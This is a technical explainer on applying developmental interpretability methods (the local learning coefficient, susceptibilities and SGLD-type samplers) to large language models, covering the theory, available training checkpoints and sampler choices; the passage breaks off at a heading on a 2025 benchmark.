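# Scaling developmental interpretability methods to frontier language models

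## What these methods measure and why model size is an obstacle

Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. The name comes from developmental biology, which explains an organism by how it grew. While most interpretability research tries to find out what the parts of a finished model do, developmental work examines checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved at successive steps of training, to find when and where in the network something new appeared. For example, two attention heads (small units of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models) might learn to work together to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

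To do this across many checkpoints, a researcher needs a number that can be computed at any checkpoint without guessing in advance what structure to look for. The field takes its numbers from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) at each checkpoint, plot it against training time and take the plateaus of the curve as boundaries between stages. Researchers then need other tests to establish what the model learned in each stage. A newer quantity, the susceptibility, measures how individual parts of the model respond to particular data. In the longer term, researchers hope to notice new capabilities as they form. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they have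 mostly matched changes in the LLC to known events after training, and nobody has yet predicted a transition in advance.

### Loss and flat directions

A network with d parameters is a point w in a d-dimensional space, and every point has a loss, which measures how badly the network with those parameters predicts. For a language model, the loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The theory uses L(w), the average over everything the data source could produce, but in practice we can compute only L_n(w), the average over n examples. The usual picture is a landscape with the parameters as map coordinates and the loss as height. Training moves the network downhill, and a checkpoint, written w*, is the point it had reached at a particular step.

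Landscapes of this kind have many flat directions, along which the parameters change but the loss does not. For example, if a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, its output depends only on the product ab, so doubling a and halving b doesn't change the output. Statisticians call a model with such redundancy singular. A model is regular if different parameters always give different predictions and its Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the predictions change in each parameter direction, is invertible everywhere. A model that fails either condition is singular. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, notes that models with hierarchical layers or hidden variables, which include neural networks, are in general singular.

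The flatness of the loss around a model's parameters reflects what the model has learned. Moving the parameters in a direction the data constrain worsens a prediction and raises the loss, while moving them in a direction the model doesn't use leaves the loss level. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) states the expectation for a single component, which is one attention head or one MLP block (the other main unit of a transformer). The more of a computation the component carries, the faster the loss should rise when its parameters move. Because flatness comes in degrees, counting steep directions doesn't fully measure how much of the network the current solution occupies. For instance, a loss that grows as the fourth power of the distance rises very slowly at first, and a plain count can't represent this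 intermediate case. Measuring the volume of the low-loss region does account for such cases.

### The volume law

Take a local minimum w* and a small ball around it in which no point has a lower loss. For a tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of the part of the ball where the loss lies within ε of L(w*). A smaller tolerance leaves less volume. Watanabe's theory gives the form of the decline, and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single minimum:

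V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)  as ε → 0

The exponent λ is the LLC, and c is a constant. The multiplicity m is a whole number, equal to 1 in the simplest cases. It exceeds 1 where equally flat valleys cross, as in the loss u²v², and the logarithm then slightly corrects the power law.

Two losses with two parameters each illustrate the exponent λ. If the loss is u² + v², the points with loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1. The second loss, (u + v)², is an example from Ji and colleagues. Raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change this loss, so its minimum is the whole line u = −v rather than a single point. The points with loss below ε form a strip along that line. Inside a ball of fixed size, the strip keeps roughly the same length as ε shrinks, but its width shrinks like √ε, so its area is proportional to ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2. If ε drops a hundredfold,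 the disc loses 99 percent of its area, while the strip loses only 90 percent.

A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2, one half for each direction, so a regular model with a billion parameters would have a λ of 500 million. A flat direction contributes nothing, and a direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power contributes a quarter, so degeneracy lowers a singular model's λ below d/2. Making a direction steeper by a constant factor does not change λ. The loss 100u² + v² has the same λ as u² + v², because the factor of 100 changes the constant c but not the exponent. Lau and colleagues point out that, when m = 1, λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the solution each time one halves an already small tolerance.

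Why λ should change when a model learns something is a separate matter, and the argument comes from Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner spreads its belief over all parameter settings and, given n examples, puts most of it on the region with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

n L_n(w*) + λ log n

This trades accuracy against complexity. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another but a λ that is 100 higher. With few examples, the simpler solution is favored. Once 0.01n exceeds 100 log n, at about 117,000 examples, the belief shifts quite abruptly to the more accurate and more complex solution. Hoogland and colleagues apply this picture to ordinary training by analogy. Gradient descent follows one path through the landscape instead of holding a distribution of beliefs, and nobody has worked out the general connection between the two. The plateaus in an LLC curve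 are therefore only candidates for stage boundaries, and each needs separate evidence that something in the model changed there.

### From a volume to an average

Nobody can measure a volume in a billion dimensions by searching it, since almost every random point at any distance from w* has a high loss. The estimator of Lau and colleagues works from draws, each a complete setting of the parameters, out of a probability distribution that already favours the right region. This is the localized posterior, and its density is proportional to

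exp( −nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2) |w − w*|² )

The first term favours low loss. Its factor nβ, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly: a large nβ keeps the draws near the valley floor, and a small one lets them spread up the walls. The second term pulls the draws back towards the checkpoint with a localization strength γ, and it stands in for the hard edge of the ball. Without it the draws could drift off to some other solution, and the result would describe that one. In practice the draws come from stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampler that starts at w* and takes small, deliberately noisy gradient steps. The estimate of the LLC is then

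λ̂ = nβ × (average of L_n over the draws − L_n(w*))

An average of losses can recover the exponent of a volume because that exponent determines how the losses of the draws are distributed. If we ignore γ and take m = 1, let t be the excess loss of a draw, meaning its height above the minimum. The volume below height t is proportional to t^λ, so the volume in a thin layer at height t is proportional to t^(λ−1). The posterior weights that layer by e^(−nβt). The heights of the draws therefore have a density proportional to t^(λ−1) e^(−nβt), which is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), and multiplying the mean by nβ gives λ. When many directions are steep, little of the volume is near the minimum, so a typical draw has a higher loss. Flat directions add volume near the minimum and lower the average. At nβ = 100, the draws for u² + v² are on average 0.01 above the minimum and those for (u +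 v)² are 0.005 above it, so multiplying by 100 gives λ = 1 and λ = 1/2.

Physicists call the same fact the equipartition theorem. Each harmonic degree of freedom of a system at temperature T has an average thermal energy of half k_B T, where k_B is the Boltzmann constant. *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (LaMont and Wiggins, 2017) works out the parallel, with the loss as the energy and the sample size as the inverse temperature. A singular model behaves like a system with fewer degrees of freedom than coordinates.

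The short derivation uses L, but a real calculation has only L_n, which includes noise from the particular examples. Watanabe proved that the result still holds for L_n when β is proportional to 1/log n. The average of L_n then exceeds its value at the best parameter by λ/(nβ), plus a random term that becomes relatively small as n grows. The support is less complete for neural networks. The proof assumes a condition on the variance of the log-likelihood ratio, and Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable that assumption is for real data. They also conjecture that replacing the ball with the Gaussian pull leaves the coefficient unchanged for suitable γ.

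The true λ is defined in the limit as ε goes to zero, and any smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves it the same. The estimate, however, is taken at a finite height in the loss landscape, and the distance |w − w*| in the pull depends on the choice of coordinates. A change of coordinates can therefore shift the estimate even though it doesn't affect λ.

### Susceptibilities from the same draws

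One number per checkpoint cannot tell which data shaped which part of the model. For that purpose Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced susceptibilities. The ingredients are an observable φ(w), meaning any function of the parameters, such as the loss on a chosen dataset, and a small shift in the data. Let q be the original data distribution and q′ another one, computer code for instance, and let a fraction h of the data come from q′ instead of q. The posterior changes, and with it the posterior average of the observable, written ⟨φ⟩_h. The susceptibility is the rate of that change at the start:

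χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩_h/dh  at h = 0

Read literally, the definition calls for a fresh round of sampling with every new mixture of data. A standard identity from statistical physics makes that unnecessary:

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL), where ΔL(w) is the loss of w on q′ minus its loss on q

The covariance is taken over draws from the unshifted posterior. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) explains the identity as a reweighting. Shifting the data by h multiplies the weight of each draw by exp(−nβhΔL(w)), up to normalization, which moves weight from draws that are comparatively bad at code to draws that are comparatively good at it. If φ tends to be high in the draws that lose weight, its average falls. If φ has no relation to ΔL, its average does not change.

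For language models, Baker and colleagues' observable for a component is the excess loss L(w) − L(w*) with every parameter outside the component fixed at its checkpoint value. They chose it because its posterior average is related to an LLC for that component alone, which makes the susceptibility a kind of rate of change of the LLC as the data change. They also narrow the shift in the data to a single next token y in a context x, which gives the per-token susceptibility −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L), where φ_C is the observable for component C and ℓ_xy is the loss on that one token. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) uses the same definition. Averaging the per-token susceptibility over the tokens of a dataset gives the susceptibility to the whole dataset, and computing it for many tokens and components gives a table with one row per token and one column per component.

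In such a table, after each component's mean is subtracted, a negative value means that changes to the component that make the token less likely also tend to raise the overall loss. Baker and colleagues interpret a negative value as the component supporting that prediction, and a positive value as the component working against it.

The LLC is thus an average over draws from the localized posterior, and a susceptibility is a covariance over draws from the same distribution. Poor sampling therefore makes both estimates unreliable.

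### Obstacles in large models

Computation is the most obvious obstacle. Lau and colleagues identify the sampler as the bottleneck of the procedure. One step of SGLD takes roughly as much computation as one step of training on a minibatch. For a language model of about 3 million parameters, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains (independent runs of the sampler) of 200 steps each at every checkpoint. Applying the same settings to all 154 released checkpoints of Pythia-1B, an open model of about a billion parameters, would take 616,000 gradient steps on a network several hundred times larger. Running separate chains for each of its 144 components would bring the total to nearly 89 million. Susceptibilities require further computation, because each draw also needs its loss on every token in the table.

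The estimates also depend on settings the user must choose: nβ, γ, the step size and the chain length. Larger models make the choice harder because the average draw has an excess loss of λ/(nβ), which grows with λ. With λ at one million and nβ at 10,000, the excess would be 100 nats per token, whereas guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a total loss of only about 11. The volume law would break down long before that point, and the draws would have nothing to do with the model under study. Keeping the average excess within 0.1 nat would require an nβ of ten million. A stronger pull γ also keeps the draws close to the model, but if it is too strong, the estimate reflects the pull and very little of the landscape.

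Theory gives exact LLCs for deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrix multiplications with no nonlinearity between them. But nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer, as Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, so there is no correct value to check an estimate against. Researchers rely a good deal on visual inspection to tune the sampler. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes a search for settings that stay stable at all the checkpoints under study, with plots of the loss against the sampling step as the main evidence. A curve that rises and levels off is a sign that the sampler has settled, but it is little evidence that the estimate is right.

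Another obstacle is that the LLC is defined only at a local minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training is not at one because the loss is still falling. Developers usually stop training large language models before the loss has stopped falling, so even the last checkpoint may not be at a minimum. Sampling around such a checkpoint can produce parameters with lower loss than w*. This lowers the average loss and can make the LLC estimate negative, which is meaningless for a volume exponent. Hoogland and colleagues still apply the estimator throughout training, with a pull toward w* strong enough to keep it stable, and leave the theoretical justification as an open problem.

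Finally, the method needs checkpoints, and outsiders have none for most large models. Companies that do grant some access to a model's internals rarely include intermediate checkpoints, the researcher Naomi Saphra told Quanta Magazine (2025), and access to more than one training run of a large model is rarer still. The lack of multiple runs matters as much as the lack of checkpoints, because small chance events early in training can permanently change how a model develops. With a single run, researchers cannot tell whether a stage in the curve is typical of such models or particular to that run.

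## Finding checkpoints and training data to measure on

A developmental curve compares a model with its earlier states, so measuring one requires a series of checkpoints from a single training run. It also requires samples of the model's training text, because a checkpoint near a minimum of the loss on that text can be far from one on other text. Measuring susceptibilities also requires particular kinds of text, such as code, to define the shift in the data. The sampler takes gradient steps, so the researcher needs access to the weights, and a service that returns only generated text is not enough. Weights rounded to a few bits also cause problems, because a sampler step can be smaller than the rounding.

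### Pythia's schedule and what it can date

Pythia meets all of these needs, which helps explain why so much of the work on large models uses it. For *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, once on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and once on a copy without near-duplicates. They saved 154 checkpoints of each model, at step 0, at powers of two from 1 to 512, and at every thousandth step up to 143,000. They also published a script that rebuilds the exact training batch used at any step.

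That script is worth using because the full Pile has 334 billion tokens and training used only 300 billion, so a random passage from the Pile may not have been used in training. The deduplicated copy has 207 billion tokens, so the models trained on it begin a second pass at around step 99,000.

Each step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, so neighbouring late checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart, which is 0.7 percent of the run. This spacing is close enough to track slow changes. For example, Biderman and colleagues found that in models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, accuracy on a task comes to depend on how often the task's terms occur in the training data. The dependence starts after step 65,000, which leaves 78 later checkpoints to track it.

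Quick changes are harder to measure. If a structure forms over 200 steps, or about 420 million tokens, it will usually fall between two late checkpoints. The curve then jumps, and a researcher can date the change to a window of 2.1 billion tokens but can't tell whether it took 200 steps or 900. If two such changes fall in the same window, the researcher can't tell which came first, which matters when testing whether one structure depends on the other. A structure that forms and dissolves within the window doesn't show up in the series. The estimates are also noisy, so a single checkpoint out of line is weak evidence. A convincing plateau needs at least three or four points in a row, which span 4 to 6 billion tokens.

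Pythia's early checkpoints are closer together, and ten of them come before the first billion tokens. But the model also changes fastest early in training, and until step 2,000 there is only about one checkpoint for each doubling of training time. Some newer models have a larger gap at the start. According to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), the first public checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), comes after a billion tokens.

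That study also plots a much coarser curve than the released checkpoints allow. It uses ten checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, spaced logarithmically between 1 billion and about 4 trillion tokens. Each was trained on about 2.5 times as much text as the one before, so the last gap is roughly 2.4 trillion tokens. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares several model families with about 20 checkpoints each. When every measurement takes a lot of compute, it makes sense to start with a similarly sparse set of checkpoints, then add more between those where the estimate changed.

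Some small models have been trained several times with different random seeds, so a researcher can check whether a stage recurs across runs before looking for it in a larger model that was trained only once. The two Pythia sizes that *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examines most closely, 14 million and 410 million parameters, each have nine additional runs with different seeds. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses open GPT-2 models of 117 million and 345 million parameters, with five seeds for each size.

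### Larger models with public checkpoints

The largest open model with public intermediate checkpoints still seems to be BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from 2022. *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2024) mentions its checkpoints in passing. Biderman and colleagues list eight checkpoints for the BLOOM family, which is the number for the model with the fewest. Eight are enough to compare early training with late training, but hardly enough to find stages.

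Among recent models with open checkpoints and training data, the largest have about 70 billion parameters. LLM360, a project that publishes whole training runs, released K2, a 65-billion-parameter model. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a release that matches each checkpoint with the exact chunk of data behind it and logs incidents such as sudden spikes in the loss. Its successor has 70 billion parameters, and *K2-V2* (2025) announces the release of the complete training data and the "full training history". That run took 1.25 million steps of 9.8 million tokens each, so a thousand steps cover nearly five times as much text as in Pythia but a smaller share of the whole run, about 0.08 percent. The Swiss Apertus 1.5 comes in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) promises its major intermediate checkpoints, all its training data, and a checkpoint for each stage of post-training,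 the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

Ai2's models are the better choice for closely spaced checkpoints. Olmo 3 has 7-billion and 32-billion versions, and Interconnects' *Olmo 3* lists full training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints for them. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses Olmo 3 checkpoints as little as 1,000 steps apart, both near the start and near the end of the 1,413,814-step main training stage. On November 30, 2026, Ai2 added a suite modelled on Pythia. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five models from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with 1,707 checkpoints in total, nearly all 1,000 steps apart. Four-fifths of their layers are recurrent, meaning they carry a running summary of the text forward instead of attending to every earlier token, so methods that treat each attention head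 as a component will need some adapting.

These newer models train in stages, each on different data. An LLC curve may jump at the boundary between stages simply because the data or the learning rate changed there. The researcher has to decide whether to measure on one dataset throughout or switch datasets when training does, and the two choices can give different curves.

Some releases have checkpoints only from the boundaries between training stages. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) offers a checkpoint from every major stage, from pretraining to reinforcement learning, for a model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion are used per token. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) reports that the European consortium OpenEuroLLM released Prelude 9B on December 2, 2026, with checkpoints from before and after the final phase of pretraining,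 but that the data for that phase is not yet public. Comparing these two checkpoints can show that an estimate changed during the phase, which covered about 2 trillion tokens, but not when it changed or whether the change was sudden.

The training data for an "open source" model may not be available. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) calls its model open source even though the training text includes a commercially licensed corpus, because one common definition allows data that the developer documents but cannot share.

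Most of the strongest downloadable models offer much less. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) distinguishes open-source models, which come with data and code, from open-weight models such as Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen, which come as trained weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Claude and GPT models are available only through an interface to their developers' servers.

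| Model | Parameters | Checkpoints from training | Training data public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | 154 per model, mostly every 1,000 steps | Yes, in exact order |
| Olmicro | 275M to 2.7B | 1,707 in all, mostly every 1,000 steps | Yes |
| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | Many, some 1,000 steps apart | Yes |
| LLM360 K2 | 65B | Yes, each matched with its data | Yes |
| K2-V2 | 70B | "Full training history" | Yes |
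| Apertus 1.5 | 8B, 70B | Major checkpoints only | Yes |
| BLOOM | 176B | About eight | Not when Pythia's training began |
| Prelude | 9B | Before and after the last phase | Except the last phase |
| Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek, Qwen | Varies | Final weights only | No |
| Claude, GPT | Undisclosed | None, and no weights | No |

Published measurements have not caught up with this supply. The largest models in the measurements that Ji and colleagues cite are a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' answers. A lack of checkpoints therefore holds outsiders back only above about 70 billion parameters, where BLOOM is a limited exception. This could change if Ai2 keeps to its release policy, because it designed the training software for the next generation of Olmo to handle models in the trillion-parameter range (Wiggers, 2026, *Introducing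 Olmo-core 3*).

### Unstable checkpoints

A released checkpoint can also be defective. In their study of compression, Urdshals and colleagues used only Pythia checkpoints from steps 2,000 to 90,000. They left out the last 53,000 steps, or 37 percent of training, because of "apparent instability in the original training runs". They also dropped step 90,000 of Pythia-14M from several analyses because its estimated LLC was very large, which they attributed to the same instability.

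A sudden spike in an LLC estimate could come from a damaged checkpoint, a faulty sampler, or a real change in the model. The first explanation has some independent support here, because the procedure Urdshals and colleagues used to round the weights to fewer values also failed at step 90,000 for both Pythia-14M and Pythia-70M. That procedure involves no sampling, so a faulty sampler can't fully explain the problem. Still, an odd LLC alone is not a good enough reason to drop a checkpoint, since a real transition might also produce one. The training loss and the size of the weights around that step are better grounds for a decision, and training logs such as K2's make them easy to check. Pythia's late checkpoints are still usable for some purposes, and Ji and colleagues measured all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B.

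### How much storage a series takes

Developers usually store weights at two bytes per parameter, so one checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes, and one of a trillion-parameter model takes 2 terabytes. The rest is multiplication:

| Series, weights only | 7 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | 14 GB | 2 TB |
| 154 checkpoints, as in Pythia | 2.2 TB | 308 TB |
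| 1,415 checkpoints, every 1,000 steps of a run as long as Olmo 3's main stage | 19.8 TB | 2.8 PB |

A 7-billion-parameter series on Pythia's schedule fits on one ordinary hard disk. A trillion-parameter series on the same schedule would take nearly three days to download at 10 gigabits per second. An outsider can download, measure and delete one checkpoint at a time, but the developer has to store the whole series. A checkpoint used to restart training takes more space. The common optimizer Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, and developers often keep a more precise copy of the weights. At four bytes each, these three values add 12 bytes per parameter, six times the size of the weights. It would be reasonable to keep weights at many steps and the full training state at only a few.

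### Working with few checkpoints

If the released checkpoints are too far apart, researchers can resume training from the last one before the change and save more often. Ai2 lists resuming training among the uses of the Olmicro checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues did something similar with Pythia, retraining the last 7 and 21 percent of the run on text with altered pronouns to measure the effect on gender bias. Researchers with enough compute can repeat a whole run. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) retrained Olmo 3 7B from scratch on Google's chips, through the main stage and the one after it, and matched the original on held-out measures. But models with matching scores can have different parameters. Small numerical differences grow during training, so a quick transition may come at a different step in the new run, and the dense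 checkpoints describe only the new run.

Researchers who train a smaller model themselves need much less compute, and they can choose the schedule and repeat the run with several seeds. Ai2 reports that pretraining the 275-million-parameter Olmicro takes about a day on one machine with eight GPUs. The 2.7-billion-parameter model takes about a week on sixteen such machines, or about 112 times as much GPU time. A thousand checkpoints of the small model would take up only about 550 gigabytes.

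How well a small model can stand in for a large one depends on the change being studied. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed a few simple tasks through Pythia's training and found that models of different sizes tend to acquire an ability after about the same number of tokens. A small run could therefore suggest which part of a large run to examine. But the dependence on term frequency that Biderman and colleagues found after step 65,000 is largely absent from models below 2.8 billion parameters, so saving more checkpoints of a small model would not have revealed it.

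Fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model on a narrower set of data, gives access to larger models. Anyone who can afford to fine-tune an open-weight model can save a checkpoint every few steps and knows exactly what data went in, even if the original training data is secret. A common method of fine-tuning freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices, so storage need not be a problem because only those matrices have to be saved at each step. Ai2 has published a short series of checkpoints for the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* uses those from every 60th step from 60 to 360, plus the final model. Measurements on fine-tuning checkpoints track what fine-tuning changed, but they can't show when the structures built in pretraining formed, because those are already in place at the first checkpoint.

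## Samplers that draw parameters near a checkpoint

Given a checkpoint and a sample of its training text, a researcher needs draws from the localized posterior. Independent draws are impractical for a neural network, so a sampler starts at w* and moves away in small random steps. The steps are designed so that, at least in theory, a long chain of them spends time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability.

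### One step of SGLD

The standard choice is SGLD, which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. In the form that Lau and colleagues use, a step from w_t to w_(t+1) is

w_(t+1) = w_t − (ε/2) nβ g_t + (ε/2) γ (w* − w_t) + √ε η_t

Here ε is the step size, g_t is the gradient of the loss on one minibatch, and η_t is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, one for each parameter. The gradient term is ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of εnβ/2. The pull toward the checkpoint w* grows in proportion to the distance from it. The noise keeps the chain from settling at a minimum. To measure a single component, the sampler updates only that component's parameters.

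In a simple example, a model has one parameter u, loss u² and a checkpoint at u = 0, and the sampler uses nβ = 100, γ = 1 and ε = 0.001. When the chain is at u = 0.1, the gradient is 0.2, so the gradient term moves u down by 0.01 and the pull toward the checkpoint moves it down by a further 0.00005. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.032, about three times the size of the gradient term, so a single step is mostly noise. A noise draw of +0.02, for example, would move the chain to about 0.11, where the loss is slightly higher. Over many steps the two balance, because the noise has no preferred direction while the gradient term always pushes toward lower loss.

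In this example we can calculate the balance exactly. In the long run, nβ times the average loss is about 0.52, while the exact posterior gives 0.4975 and the true λ is 0.5. The sampler's value is higher than the posterior's because the gradient changes over the course of each step, but the sampler uses its value at the start. With a step size above 0.02, each step would overshoot the minimum and land farther from it than it started, and the chain would diverge.

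Steps that are too small cause the opposite error. The chain starts at w*, where the excess loss is zero, so early draws make the estimate too low. The average excess loss reaches about half its long-run value after three steps with the loss u², but takes about 230 steps with the much flatter loss 0.01u².

Each SGLD step takes little compute because the forward pass for the gradient also gives the minibatch loss, which Lau and colleagues use as an unbiased estimate of L_n(w_t). They shuffle the dataset once and take consecutive batches from it. Using minibatches also makes the gradient noisy. Halving the step size ε halves this gradient noise in each step but reduces the noise that SGLD adds deliberately by a factor of only about 1.4, so the deliberate noise dominates when ε is small enough.

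### Why exact samplers do not fit

The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) eliminates the step-size error by accepting or rejecting each proposed Langevin step, with a probability that depends on the posterior density at the old and new points. After a rejection, the chain stays where it was. With this correction, a long enough chain samples the right distribution.

Each step of the exact method needs the loss and its gradient on the whole dataset, because the posterior density contains L_n. For Pythia, one gradient over all 300 billion training tokens would take about as much computation as the training run itself. A smaller fixed sample makes the exact method possible but still compute-intensive. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* uses an estimation dataset of 2,048 examples in batches of 128 for its models, so a full pass would take 16 times as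 much computation as a minibatch step.

Running the acceptance test on a minibatch doesn't solve the problem, because the test multiplies the difference in loss, including the minibatch noise, by nβ. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) say such tests are typically either ineffective or inefficient. They keep every step and calculate the acceptance probability only to check for a wrong step size.

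SGLD therefore lacks the formal guarantee, and whether this matters in practice has to be tested. Furman and Lau compared SGLD with MALA on a small network with about 800 weights, using datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples and the same step size for both samplers. The estimates were nearly identical at every dataset size, and SGLD saved more computation as the dataset grew. Minibatches did no visible harm here, but the comparison can't be repeated on models where MALA, which uses the full dataset, is too slow to run.

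### Preconditioning and momentum

In a large network, a more serious problem than minibatch noise is that the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. The sharpest direction limits the step size, so the chain moves slowly along flatter ones. If one direction has 10,000 times the curvature of another, the chain needs thousands of steps to spread out along the flatter one, even at the largest stable step size.

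Preconditioning gives each parameter its own step size. The version based on RMSProp, an optimizer from ordinary training, keeps a running average v_i of the squared gradient of each parameter i and sets

v_i ← b v_i + (1 − b) g_i²,  ε_i = ε / (√v_i + a)

where b, a number below 1, controls how quickly old gradients fade, and the small constant a prevents division by zero. The sampler then takes the SGLD step with ε_i in place of ε. Parameters with large gradients take small steps, and parameters with small gradients take large ones. The noise changes along with the gradient term and the pull, so a fixed set of step sizes would leave the target distribution as it was and only change how fast the chain explores it. In practice the step sizes change during the run. An exact treatment would need a further correction, which the usual implementation omits.

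Furman and Lau show why this matters with ReLU networks, where multiplying one layer's weights by a factor and dividing the next layer's by it should leave the LLC unchanged. They varied the factor over eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed the same within statistical error. But they set the preconditioning by hand to match the rescaling, and without preconditioning the steps would have had to be prohibitively small.

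RMSProp can't fix every mismatch, since it sets a step size for each parameter separately. The loss (u + v)² + 0.0001(u − v)² is steep in the direction where u and v rise together and nearly flat in the direction where u rises and v falls. Both parameters have nearly the same gradient, so they get nearly the same step size, and the chain still moves slowly along the flat direction.

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) compares SGLD and its RMSProp version with three other samplers. One of these, based on the Adam optimizer, extends the RMSProp version by replacing the current minibatch gradient with a running average of recent ones. The average smooths out minibatch noise but lags behind the current gradient.

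Stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) gives the parameters momentum. The gradient and the pull toward the checkpoint change the momentum, and the momentum changes the parameters. Friction slows the motion, while noise keeps it going. A sampler that keeps moving in the same direction can cross a long, flat valley in the loss landscape faster than one that moves in a new random direction at every step.

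The stochastic-gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat (SGNHT) adjusts the friction during sampling. Minibatch noise adds extra energy, which would make the draws spread too widely if the friction were fixed. The thermostat raises the friction when the momentum is too large and lowers it when the momentum is too small.

| Sampler | Change to the SGLD step | Extra values stored |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | None | None |
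| RMSProp SGLD | Separate step size for each parameter | One per parameter |
| Adam-like SGLD | Separate step sizes and averaged gradients | Two per parameter |
| SGHMC | Momentum with fixed friction | One per parameter |
| SGNHT | Momentum with self-adjusting friction | One per parameter, plus the friction |

Every sampler in the table also needs the current parameters, the gradient and a copy of the checkpoint for the pull toward it. At four bytes per value, each full set of values for a 7-billion-parameter model takes 28 gigabytes. Plain SGLD needs about 84 gigabytes and the Adam-like version about 140, before counting the memory for the forward and backward passes. Sampling one component at a time avoids most of the memory for extra copies, because only that component's parameters need them.

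Researchers haven't settled on one sampler. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* uses RMSProp SGLD, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses a similar preconditioned SGLD on agents trained by reinforcement learning. Ji and colleagues use plain SGLD on Pythia-1B and scale the step sizes by hand for heads, MLP blocks, layers and the full model.

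### Deep linear networks as a test

Deep linear networks are the natural test for a sampler, because theory gives their exact LLCs. The output of such a network is W_M ⋯ W_2 W_1 x. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the deep network's loss landscape is far more complicated. For example, multiplying one layer by an invertible matrix and the next layer by its inverse changes the parameters but not the output.

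In 2024 the mathematician Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for the learning coefficient of these networks. For M layers of equal width H that together compute a matrix of rank r, it reduces to

λ = r(2H − r)/2 + (M + 1)(H − r)²/(4M)

plus a correction of at most M/16. The first term is half the number of independent values in a rank-r matrix. The second comes from the capacity that the network doesn't use, and it shrinks as the network gets deeper. Take ten layers of width 1,000 and a rank of 500. The network has 10 million parameters, so a regular model of that size would have a λ of 5 million, but the formula gives 443,750. That is even lower than the 500,000 of a single matrix computing the same function. Such a network is large and highly degenerate, and its λ can be calculated in a moment.

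Furman and Lau used the formula for the first large test. They generated random networks in six size groups, from about 1,000 to 100 million parameters, with 2 to 40 layers in the largest group, and reduced the rank of about half of the matrices. They sampled with plain SGLD, tuned once for each group, running 50,000 steps per network at the larger sizes and discarding the first 90 percent as burn-in. The estimates followed the theoretical values closely across the whole range, both at minima that Furman and Lau had constructed and at minima that training had found.

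Two details weaken the result a little. Some chains diverged, and Furman and Lau obtained estimates for 54 networks in the largest group, compared with about 100 in most of the others. Also, the formula gives the global learning coefficient, the smallest LLC among all the best parameter settings, but Furman and Lau estimated the LLC at randomly chosen minima, where the true value could be higher. They expected the two values to be close but didn't know whether they were, so an estimate that matched the formula could still have been too low.

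Furman and Lau also tried the estimator on networks during training. Deep linear networks that start from small weights learn in stages, and each stage adds one to the rank of the matrix they compute. The estimated LLC rose as each stage began. Furman and Lau replaced the correct outputs in the dataset with the network's own outputs at each checkpoint, so that every checkpoint was a true minimum of the loss.

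### The 2025 benchmark

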